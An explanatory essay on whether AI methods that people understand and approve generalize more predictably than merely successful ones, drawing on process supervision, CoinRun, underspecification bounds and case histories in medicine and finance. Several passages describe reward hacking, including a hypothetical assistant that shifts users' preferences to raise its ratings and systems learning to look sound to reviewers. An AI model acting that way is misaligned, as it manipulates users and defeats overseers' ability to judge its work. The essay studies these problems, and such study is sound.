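# Whether human-endorsed methods generalize more predictably than merely successful ones

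## What does it mean to say that endorsed methods generalize more predictably?

A recurring idea in AI safety is that an AI system will behave more predictably in unfamiliar conditions if it uses methods that people understand and approve of than if it uses methods that survived training only because they succeeded. Developers can reward a system for its results or for its methods. Rewarding methods usually takes more effort, because someone has to know the task well enough to inspect the work. If the idea is right, that inspection helps make the system more predictable in new conditions, a benefit that a good test score cannot show.

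An endorsed method is one that people have examined, understand well enough to explain, and approve before they see its results in new conditions, such as a bridge design that engineers derive from the strength of steel. A merely successful method is one that people, or an automatic training procedure, kept because it scored well, whether or not anyone understands it. A folk remedy that lasted because patients tended to recover is merely successful until somebody works out why it helps. The comparison is interesting only between methods that work about equally well where people developed them, since otherwise the better performance is already a reason to prefer one.

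### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

Most of the debate concerns machine learning, in which a system adjusts itself to raise a score instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high one. The reward depends only on the final result under outcome supervision, and on the steps the system takes under process supervision. For a language model, those steps are usually the lines of its reasoning trace, the working it writes before or alongside an answer.

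Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64, strikes out the two sixes, and writes 1/4. Outcome supervision rewards this in full because the answer is correct, while process supervision penalises the striking out. The same trick turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2.

Moving from the lucky fractions to ordinary ones is a small distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions in which a method was developed and those in which people use it. Cases from the new conditions are off-distribution, and a method generalizes to the extent that it still works on them. Anyone who can read the working can predict this failure. With a black box, a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, they would discover the failure only when it happened.

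A system can also score well on the training measure in a way its designers did not want, which is called reward hacking. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) describe a hypothetical assistant trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction. It might nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The ratings would then rise, and developers could not detect the problem from the ratings alone.

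### CoinRun, a merely successful method

The standard example of success that does not generalize comes from the video game CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents handle levels they were not trained on. The character starts at the far left of each level and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill on contact. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

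Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind, with the coin always beside the wall at the right-hand end. Then they moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, mostly passing the coin by. They had learned to go right, which had earned exactly the same reward during training as fetching the coin, so their scores had not shown which of the two they were learning. To check that the agents were not heading for the wall, the researchers made it permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, the agent went through and kept going right.

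In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain that gap, even if the standard agent had not learned to seek coins. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved performance, and in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

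These experiments are several years old and used game-playing networks without language, so they are weak evidence about current systems. They show that a network can get top scores in training and then pursue the wrong goal, but not that human approval would have helped. The remedy was more varied training, which still rewarded only the outcome. An overseer watching the original levels would have seen a character jump over obstacles and pick up a coin, with no single move to object to.

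Langosco and colleagues also distinguish this failure from mistakes in specifying the reward. A system that exploits a badly chosen reward scores highly on it, but in the new levels the CoinRun agents scored poorly on the same reward they had trained for. Removing every opportunity to game the reward would therefore not fix the CoinRun problem. This matters for the history of the claim because most of its early defenders were arguing about gaming.

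### Who has claimed what

The idea goes back at least to 2014, when Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes the action it expects an overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. It is guided by an approval signal, which is a reward based on an overseer's judgement of an action, made without seeing the action's consequences. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a later training method, builds on the same idea.

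Christiano argued that in a situation nobody foresaw, the agent would do what the overseer most approved of there, so designers would not have to decide in advance what it should do. If they got the set-up slightly wrong, he argued, the agent would more likely be passive than hostile. This is a claim about how the design fails, and only loosely about how well it performs. He accepted that performance would suffer in some cases, since the agent acts only on what looks good both to itself and to the overseer, and is therefore limited by the weaker judge of the two. The argument also assumes that the agent can correctly predict approval in the unforeseen situation, which itself requires generalization.

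*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) contains the passage that comes nearest to the claim in its general form. It was published by Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. The post notes that engineers and astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and its modules, not because they had watched very similar projects succeed. Programmers trust a new algorithm in the same way, by reasoning about what each line does. These examples explain how people can be confident without a track record, but the post does not address whether such confidence is better founded than confidence based on one.

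Ought gives different reasons for preferring process. For tasks such as forecasting over decades, outcome data are expensive or impossible to collect, which leaves little but process to supervise. And a system optimised for an outcome measure will eventually game that measure. Neither reason implies that an endorsed method holds up better under distribution shift. Ought even concedes that in computer vision and language processing, systems with a human-designed structure lost to systems trained end to end on results, and now do much worse on standard benchmarks.

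The explicit claim about off-distribution behaviour appears in the comments on the copy that Ought posted to the forum LessWrong, where one reader wrote that optimising an outcome measure on some training distribution, with no insight into the process, risks unwanted behaviour outside that distribution. Another reader doubted the whole contrast. This reader expected to predict a machine-learning system's failures better than those of an equally capable program made of thousands of human-written lines, if told which outcome the system was optimised for and in which environment. The objection has some merit, because a person can understand and approve every module of a large program and still not foresee what the modules will do together. Understanding the parts must therefore amount to understanding the whole before it can give the predictability that the telescope example suggests.

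Uesato and colleagues made the gaming argument more precise. Suppose people rate each action on its own merits rather than by the satisfaction users report later. An action that shifts users' preferences then earns nothing from the shift, because the later change cannot alter the action's rating. The system can still influence its users, but the reward no longer reinforces doing so. This is a good argument about what the reward reinforces, but it leaves open what the system does when its surroundings change.

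The phrase "endorsed by humans" comes from OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced a model trained on human judgments of individual steps in mathematical solutions. The paper behind the announcement, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), argued that rewarding approved steps makes reasoning more readable and rewards good reasoning directly, whereas outcomes are an imperfect proxy that a model could learn to game. Training on steps kept its advantage over training on outcomes when tested on fresh exam questions, which the paper described as a modest amount of shift. OpenAI said it was unknown how far the results would generalize beyond mathematics.

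Later work suggests that process supervision is less necessary for learning than it had seemed. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the training data cover the possible cases, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model only for correctly judging whether a final answer is right, and uses those rewards to improve how the model checks individual steps. If results like these hold up, the case for paying people to inspect steps must rest more on the other benefits of inspection, including any gain in predictability.

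### What endorsement consists of

People can understand a method without approving of it. After the experiment with the permeable wall, Langosco and colleagues understood their agents' rule quite well, but nobody who wanted the agents to collect coins would approve of it. It is more troublesome when people approve a method they don't understand. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano described an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with an argument in physics that nobody can follow. People can sign off and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the system could do. Signing off is approval of a sort, but if people go on accepting such designs because they work, they are relying on a merely successful method.

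It also matters when the person judges an action. Ought gives the example of an AI adviser for business decisions, which developers could train towards actions that look good in hindsight, based on their returns, or towards actions that look good to a human supervisor in advance. Approving actions in hindsight is a form of outcome supervision, even though a person gives the approval.

The published experiments fall between the two. The people who labelled steps for Lightman and colleagues could see the correct final answer, because it sometimes helped them sort out misunderstandings. Those who worked for Uesato and colleagues saw a full reference solution. Their labels therefore mix a judgement that a step is sound with knowledge of whether the solution reached the right answer. A labeller who knows that an answer is wrong will look harder for the faulty line. The methods still count as endorsed,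 because the definition requires only that approval come before results in the new conditions.

Rewarding endorsed steps also doesn't guarantee that a model learns an endorsed method. Process supervision rewards steps that people approve, and in a language model those steps are text. Uesato and colleagues point out that the written reasoning need not represent the computation inside the network, so people may approve every line of a reasoning trace without understanding how the model arrives at its answers.

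### Three meanings of "predictable"

"Generalizes more predictably" can mean that a method's performance drops little on average when conditions change, that its performance varies little, or that people can predict what it will do. An invented example shows how much these meanings differ. Two methods are tested under the same five new conditions and scored out of 100 in each.

| | Method A | Method B |
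|---|---|---|
| Scores in the five conditions | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 95, 95, 95, 95, 45 |
| Average score | 60 | 85 |
| Average loss (100 minus the score) | 40 | 15 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0 | 20 |
| Worst score | 60 | 45 |

B has a much lower average loss than A. Spread is how much a method's performance varies across new conditions and across repeated training runs. Only the conditions vary here, and A has a much smaller spread than B. A cautious user might prefer A because its worst case is better, even though its performance is always mediocre.

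Forecast error is the gap between what people predict a system will do in a new case and what it does. It can't be calculated from the table alone, because it also depends on the forecasters. One measure is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. Someone who has only ever seen B succeed forecasts 95 throughout, misses by 50 once, and has an error of about 22. Someone who knows that B fails in one condition out of five, but not which one, minimizes the error by forecasting 85 every time. The error is then 20, the same as the spread. Someone who understands B well enough to identify the condition where it fails has an error of zero. Method A can produce a larger error than any of these, even though its results never vary. If people approve of A so warmly that they expect 90 everywhere, their error is 30.

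The same distinctions apply to the CoinRun agents. Their average reward in the new levels was poor, but they behaved consistently across repeated training runs, so the spread was small in that respect. A forecaster who assumed that the agents were after the coin would have been badly wrong, while one who knew that they moved right would have correctly predicted all 114 outcomes in the permeable-wall test.

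These meanings are easy to confuse because ordinary words such as "reliable" cover all of them. Lightman and colleagues call a scoring model more reliable when it picks out correct solutions more often. This describes average performance, and a model with a high average can still fail in ways nobody could have predicted.

Low forecast error has practical value beyond peace of mind. A person who can identify the one condition where B fails can use A there and B in the other four, for an average of 88, which is better than either method achieves alone. Without that knowledge, they must choose between A, which averages 60, and B, which averages 85 but scores 45 in a condition they can't identify. If each new training run of B moves the failure to a different condition, knowing where the last version failed doesn't help predict where the next one will.

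## Why expect a method people understand to hold up in new conditions?

When two methods have the same score, any reason to prefer the approved one has to come from the approval itself. There are four main arguments that approval provides such a reason. First, it may be extra evidence that a method relies on something lasting. Second, it may rule out most of the methods that merely happened to fit. Third, it often draws on knowledge of causes, and those causes may stay the same when the surroundings change. Fourth, people who understand a method can work out what it will do in an untried case. Each argument depends on an assumption that can fail, and the fourth concerns only forecast error.

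### Approval as extra evidence

Suppose 1,000 methods all succeed in training, and 100 of them are stable, meaning they rely on a relation that will still hold in the new conditions. Test scores cannot separate these 100 from the rest, so a method picked at random has a 10% chance of being stable. Now suppose reviewers inspect every method and approve 80% of the stable ones and 20% of the others. They approve 80 stable methods and 180 others, so about 31% of the approved methods are stable. Approval roughly triples the chance of getting a stable method, but more than two thirds of the approved methods will still fail in the new conditions.

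The gain comes entirely from the ratio between the two approval rates. If stricter reviewers approved 40% of the stable methods and 10% of the others, 31% of the methods they approved would still be stable, but they would reject more good methods. A second reviewer helps much more if the two make mistakes independently, but adds nothing if the same things mislead both.

| | Stable methods approved (of 100) | Other methods approved (of 900) | Stable share of approved methods |
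|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One review | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Two independent reviews | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| One review, after training for approval | 80 | 630 | 11% |

The last row shows a possible result of training systems to win approval. Reviewers come to pass 70% of the unstable methods, and review achieves almost nothing. Process supervision carries this risk because it is a form of training for approval. Reviewers normally learn something from the fact that a finished method looks sound, but they learn less once training has rewarded looking sound, because unsound methods will then tend to look sound too. How far systems game approval in practice is an empirical question, but the argument needs reviewers who can still tell the two kinds of method apart after such training.

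Nobody knows these approval rates for real reviewers, and a selection rule that experts use widely can have no such power. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested one such rule in genetics. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Some variants nearly always occur together, which makes it hard to tell from the data which of them matters, so researchers often use a standard heuristic to pick one representative from each cluster. The team built 1,000 scores for predicting eye pressure, each with a different choice of representatives. One of them followed the heuristic.

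All the scores did about equally well on people from the mainly British population that supplied the training data, with the heuristic's version slightly ahead. Results varied far more on non-British participants, and the heuristic's version did no better than the others. Reviewers who were no more discerning than the heuristic would leave the 10% in the example at 10%. But the heuristic is a statistical convenience that requires no knowledge of what a variant does in the body, so the result is stronger evidence against trusting established practice than against trusting understanding.

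### Fewer candidates

The genetic scores are an example of what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on fresh data from the training conditions. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that determines all the chance elements of a training run.

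Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, how many days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or D individually. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected in the first scenario and about 1.5% in the second.

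Epidemiologists use outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus, to narrow down D. People who know how a disease works can therefore discard most of the pairs of numbers that fit the early curve. The model's equations are short enough for anyone with some mathematics to follow, but someone who approved the model for that reason, without checking the numbers in the equations, would not know how high the peak would be.

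Large neural networks show the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on distorted ones. They also trained ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of these versions were similarly calibrated on the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth.

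The same problem occurs in recent systems built on language models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted one such speech-recognition system six times, changing only the seed. Word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The version that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on Common Voice. For a larger system, tested with only three seeds, the range on Common Voice was 2.66 points.

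Model size may help more generally. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that when larger language models are trained with different seeds, their predictions become more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. Predictions converged more slowly and less reliably for rare words than for common ones, so size may help least where training examples are scarce.

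Models trained on an underspecified task can still all behave the same way. In CoinRun, "fetch the coin" and "go right" fitted the training levels equally well, yet the agents consistently went right. If the learner's own tendencies favor the same rule every time, retraining it with a new seed won't reveal that another rule fitted equally well.

Approval could reduce underspecification by ruling out candidates. Learning theory gives a precise value for a smaller set, as long as the conditions stay the same. Let H be the set of candidate methods, |H| the number of methods in it, and n the number of independent training cases. For one method that somebody fixed in advance, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its training error rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But training picks whichever of the |H| methods looks best, and any of them could have been lucky. The probability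 that at least one of them was that lucky is at most |H| times as large. Setting |H|e^(−2nε²) equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound, which holds for every method in H at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With 10,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.187 for a set of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates and about 0.029 for a set of 2²⁰ (roughly a million). So a method that makes no mistakes in training has a true error rate of at most 18.7% if it came from the larger set and at most 2.9% if it came from the smaller one. A method from the larger set may still do much better than 18.7%.

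The lower figure applies only if reviewers settle their standards before they see the training data. Endorsement alone does not ensure this, because it can come after training. Suppose that training searches 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates and returns one, which the reviewers then approve. Counting only that candidate would make the added term 0.012, which is too low because the search had 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chances of finding a lucky fit. The correct count is the number of methods the reviewers would have approved, whatever the data had looked like. They don't have to list these methods, but good training results must not influence which ones they approve.

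The benefit can also come without human approval. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a more general bound in which each candidate h has a weight P(h), again fixed in advance, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that equal weights reduce this bound to the textbook version. For a candidate with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the added term is 0.029 whether there are a million other candidates or 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

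Wilson therefore argues that a learner can keep a huge set of candidates so long as it prefers simple ones. In one demonstration on three problems, a flexible curve with a penalty on its more complicated terms did at least as well as a simple curve and an unpenalised flexible one, with any amount of data. Strict limits can also do harm. Models with a mild preference for symmetrical solutions often matched strictly symmetrical models when the symmetry was exact, and did much better when it was only approximate.

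This considerably weakens the argument from fewer candidates, since ordinary training may already have a useful preference for simple methods. But simple methods are not always the ones people want. "Go right" is arguably a simpler rule than "find the coin and fetch it", in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong rule. Approval could still help rule out methods that are simple but wrong.

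A larger gap in the argument is that neither bound covers distribution shift, because both assume that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound for methods that people develop in one set of conditions and use in another. Apart from a term for sampling error, it is

error in new conditions ≤ error in old conditions + d/2 + λ

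Here d measures how differently the candidates behave in the two sets of conditions. Two candidates may disagree with each other more often in one set of conditions than in the other, and d/2 is the largest such difference in disagreement rate over all pairs. The other term, λ, is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single candidate achieves.

Removing candidates leaves fewer pairs to compare, so d falls or stays the same. It also leaves fewer candidates to pick the best from, so λ rises or stays the same. The table gives invented figures for a set of candidates and two ways reviewers might narrow it down.

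| | All candidates | Approved set that keeps a good method | Approved set whose members share a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in old conditions | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| d/2 | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| λ | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Ceiling on error in new conditions | 37% | 20% | 50% |

In the last column, reviewers with a common blind spot have approved methods that agree with each other and fail together. In the extreme case, only one method is approved. There are then no disagreements, so d is zero, and λ is the method's error in the old conditions plus its error in the new ones. The bound reduces to the statement that the method's error in the new conditions is no greater than itself plus a non-negative amount, which is always true and so puts no limit on that error.

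Narrowing the set also makes the risk harder to check. People can estimate d from new cases without knowing the right answers, because it depends only on how often candidates disagree, but they need those answers to measure λ. So reviewers who narrow the set reduce d, which they could have measured in advance, and may increase λ, which they have to take on trust. The argument works if the approved set still contains a method that does well in both sets of conditions, but the mathematics does not guarantee that. As Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) observe in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, successful learning under shift depends on similarities between the two sets of conditions, which approval cannot create.

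### Knowing the cause

Reviewers would have more reason to trust the methods they approve if they knew that those methods relied on causes. Low air pressure helps cause storms and also moves a barometer's needle, so both the pressure and the reading predict storms. If someone bends the needle, the reading no longer predicts storms, but the pressure still affects the weather. A cause may keep its effect when conditions change, while a mere association lasts only as long as whatever produced it. People who understand why a method works often know whether it relies on a cause or an association.

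*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a network ranked the patient who died as the higher risk 86% of the time on one dataset. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features of the patient, did so 77% of the time. On one of the project's datasets, a less accurate system that produced readable rules learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

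The rule was true of the data. Doctors considered pneumonia especially dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care. According to *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017), these patients also tended to seek treatment sooner. The care worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

Acting on the rule would still have been dangerous. About 11% of the patients in the 2015 paper's dataset died. Suppose, with invented figures, that 25% of those with asthma would die at home and 5% die in intensive care. The records then show only the 5% death rate, and a model correctly learns that these patients have less than half the average risk. If the hospital uses that prediction to treat them as outpatients, 25% of them die. Their low risk depended on the intensive care they no longer receive, so in this case deploying the model causes the distribution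 shift.

An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data. Dropping the asthma rule would, if anything, have lowered the score. Retraining with different seeds would not have helped, because any accurate model would tend to learn the pattern. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. The wrong relation fits the training data better than the right one, whereas in an underspecified problem both fit equally well. Another of their examples is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. In such cases the better method scores lower in the old conditions, so nobody would choose it without a reason other than its score.

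People caught the asthma rule because they could read it. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a scientist's account of the project, the researchers asked the doctors about the rule, and the doctors worked out why it was probably a true pattern. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to repair that fault, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they worried about faults they had not found. For instance, if pregnant women had also received especially intensive care, a network might have learned to send them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing one number.

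Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to data on 14,199 patients from the project. It has a separate graph for each feature of the patient, showing how much each value adds to or subtracts from a risk score, and a few more graphs for pairs of features. It was slightly more accurate than two opaque methods, ranking patients correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.6% and 84.9%. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which the original project had not recognised. The researchers suspected the same explanation, that these patients had received earlier and more intensive care.

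The case therefore shows that inspection is useful but limited. Experts who had readable models in the 1990s noticed one dangerous pattern and apparently overlooked two others of the same kind. Caruana and colleagues warn that the readable model's graphs show correlations, not causes, and that some would change if researchers added or removed other features and retrained it. The doctors already knew why patients with asthma did well, and the model showed them a pattern they could question. The neural network never decided who went home, so nobody knows how many patients it would have harmed, or how many its greater accuracy would have saved.

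Whether a relation is stable also depends on how people use it. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana describes the unrepaired model as good for health insurers, who want to predict what happens to patients under their usual care. It needs repair only when it guides treatment. Reviewers who approve the model without asking what it is for could be right if an insurer uses it to predict outcomes but wrong if a doctor uses it to choose treatment.

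A real cause can have different effects in different places. In the newer model, the risk of death jumps slightly at age 67. One explanation Caruana and colleagues consider is that many patients in the 1990s retired at about 65, which may have changed their activity, health insurance and willingness to seek care early. If so, retirement does affect the risk, but the jump would probably move or disappear in a country with a different retirement age or free health care. The argument from causes therefore holds only if people have identified the cause correctly, the method relies on it, and it works the same way in the new conditions. Researchers can test the last requirement by comparing how well two kinds of predictors work in new places: those built only on presumed causes, and those that use any variable correlated with the outcome.

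### Working out the answer in advance

A person who understands a method can work out what it would do in a case nobody has tried, even if the method is a bad one, such as simplifying fractions by striking out matching digits. If this argument is right, understanding a method makes forecasts of its performance more accurate, but does not change its average performance or how much that performance varies.

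Anyone with a calculator and the readable pneumonia model's graphs can make this kind of prediction, because the model adds up a score for each feature. The starting score is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. An age of 86 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If every other feature contributes nothing, the total is at least about −0.85, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts into a risk of at least about 30%.

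The graphs can also show a problem before it occurs. The heart-rate graph had a strange shape, and Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The people who compiled the data had apparently treated all such rates as normal and entered them as 0. If another hospital adopted the model and entered the actual rates, most of its patients would fall in a range for which the model has no data. A user of a black box could discover this by testing it on a patient with a heart rate of 80, but only if they thought to try that.

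The argument is weaker when people already have the new case, because they can run a copy of the system on it and see what it does, whether or not they understand the system. Understanding is useful when they can't run the system first or don't know which cases to try. They then have to use their understanding to work out where to look for surprises, which is harder than following the method's steps on a given case.

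Larger models are even harder to check. Caruana and colleagues built a second model of the same readable kind to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features and more than 4,000 graphs. Each graph is as easy to read as those in the pneumonia model, but the researchers accept that experts cannot carefully examine every graph in a model of that size. They explained its predictions for three patients using the six most important graphs for each. Often fewer than 100 graphs matter for one patient, so an expert can still check an individual prediction, but it is harder to check in advance for every kind of patient the model might misjudge.

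Even a small model can be hard to run in one's head. The epidemic model has only two unknown numbers, but few people could guess that the same early growth leads to a peak of 30% with one pair of values and 1.5% with another. The argument thus assumes that people can carry out the steps correctly and that the system follows those steps. The second assumption is doubtful for language models, whose written reasoning may not match the computation that produces the answer. Experiments can test both assumptions together by asking people to predict a system's output, then comparing forecasts from people who have seen how the system works with forecasts from people who have seen only its past results.

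## When have approved methods failed, and unexplained ones held?

People approved drugs, financial models and computer programs long before anyone proposed supervising an AI system's reasoning. Some of those methods were later used in conditions where nobody had tried them. These cases fall into four groups, depending on whether people could explain the method and whether it kept working.

| | Kept working | Stopped working |
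|---|---|---|
| Approved | Webb telescope | Heart-rhythm drugs, Gaussian copula, expert systems |
| Unexplained | Aspirin, the wheel experiment | Maize in Europe, Go programs |

The number of cases in each group doesn't show whether approved methods fail more or less often than unexplained ones, because the cases were chosen from a skewed record. Textbooks cover approved drugs that killed patients, not those that worked as expected, and most folk remedies that did nothing have vanished without a record. Comparing failure rates would require listing every method of some kind before knowing how it turned out, then following them all. The cases are still useful for seeing how approval can go wrong.

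### The Webb telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope, Ought's example of trust without a track record, worked. It launched folded up in December 2021, then opened a sunshield the size of a tennis court and a mirror made of 18 segments. Engineers understood the materials and mechanisms, but they couldn't test the whole telescope on the ground in the combined weightlessness, vacuum and deep cold of space. NASA had counted 344 parts or steps whose failure could have ended the mission, and none of them failed.

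The engineers had based their forecast of this success on testing as well as understanding. In 2018, screws and washers came loose from the sunshield's cover during a test that imitated the noise of a launch, revealing a fault that the design reviews had missed. The engineers' understanding helped them choose which conditions to imitate, and the tests then showed them where they were wrong.

### Heart drugs that raised deaths

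After a heart attack, the lower chambers of the heart often beat too early, and survivors who have many of these extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed several drugs that suppressed the extra beats, believing this would save lives. They knew what the drugs did to the heartbeat and could explain why that should help.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats helped patients. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 2,309 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave them encainide, flecainide or moricizine to see whether one of the drugs suppressed the beats. One did in 1,727 patients (75%), and only these patients were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo. So for every patient in the comparison, a drug had already suppressed the extra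 beats, which is what doctors approved it for.

The results for encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months, were these:

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

That is about 46 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients, and the investigators stopped this part of the trial. A fuller count included 432 patients on encainide and 425 on its placebo, and 323 on flecainide and 318 on its placebo. Of these, 63 patients died on the drugs and 26 on placebo. Fainting, angina and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so watching for these warning signs would not have alerted a doctor to the danger. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that the trial of moricizine continued as CAST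 II, but its investigators also stopped it early, in 1992, because of higher mortality.

Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, called the results especially surprising because these patients had faced only a moderate risk of dying from arrhythmia. But there had been warnings, including a British trial planned in 1980 in which 9 of 48 patients given lorcainide, a drug of the same class, died, compared with 1 of 47 given placebo. If lorcainide had no effect on deaths, a difference at least this unfavorable to the drug would occur in fewer than 1% of such trials.

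John Hampton, one of the investigators, wrote in a 2015 article for the James Lind Library that they put the deaths down to chance because the overall death rate was about what they had expected, the causes of death showed no pattern, and they had set out to study heart rhythm. By that measure the drug had succeeded. Several journals rejected the paper, which did not appear until 1993. Doubts about whether drugs of this class did any good had been in print since 1983, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. The approved explanation failed to predict the deaths, and it also made them easier to dismiss, because it had led researchers to treat heart rhythm as the result that mattered.

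### Pricing mortgage securities

Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on them in layers. The riskiest layer took the first losses. The safest lost money only if more than, say, 20% of the loans defaulted, so its value depended on how likely borrowers were to default together. In 2000 David X. Li published a way to calculate that likelihood with a formula called the Gaussian copula. Banks and rating agencies came to use versions of it on many kinds of debt, including mortgage securities.

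The simplest version gives each loan i a hidden score:

xᵢ = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · eᵢ

Here M is a random number that all the loans share, which stands for the state of the economy, and eᵢ is a random number for loan i alone. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A loan defaults if its score falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets so that each loan has the right chance of default, p. The correlation ρ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much the loans fail together. In a very large pool, the chance that more than a fraction k of the loans default is

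Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) · Φ⁻¹(k)) / √ρ )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a number drawn from the bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. The table gives this chance for k = 20%, the point at which the safest layer starts to lose money.

| Chance that each loan defaults | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 15% |

With a 5% default risk on each loan, raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.30 raises the risk to the safest layer from about 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 23. Anyone who could read the formula could work this out, but they could not get the right value of ρ from it, and the available data came largely from years when American house prices were rising.

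Then prices fell across the country at once, and borrowers defaulted more often and closer together. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Standard & Poor's, a rating agency, had put the five-year chance of default at 0.12% for its top-rated collateralised debt obligations (securities assembled from layers of other debts), but about 28% of them defaulted.

Li himself warned in 2005 that people were trusting the model's output too much. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears later interviewed people in these markets and found that many modellers knew the formula's faults. Banks kept it partly because a shared model made it easier to agree on prices and record profits. So it is doubtful that the people who understood the copula best ever endorsed it for this use. Many investors approved the securities after seeing little more than a rating.

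### Expert systems

An expert system is a program made of if-then rules that specialists supply and approve. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers wrote one called MYCIN, which used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time. Five members of Stanford's medical faculty scored between 42.5% and 62.5%.

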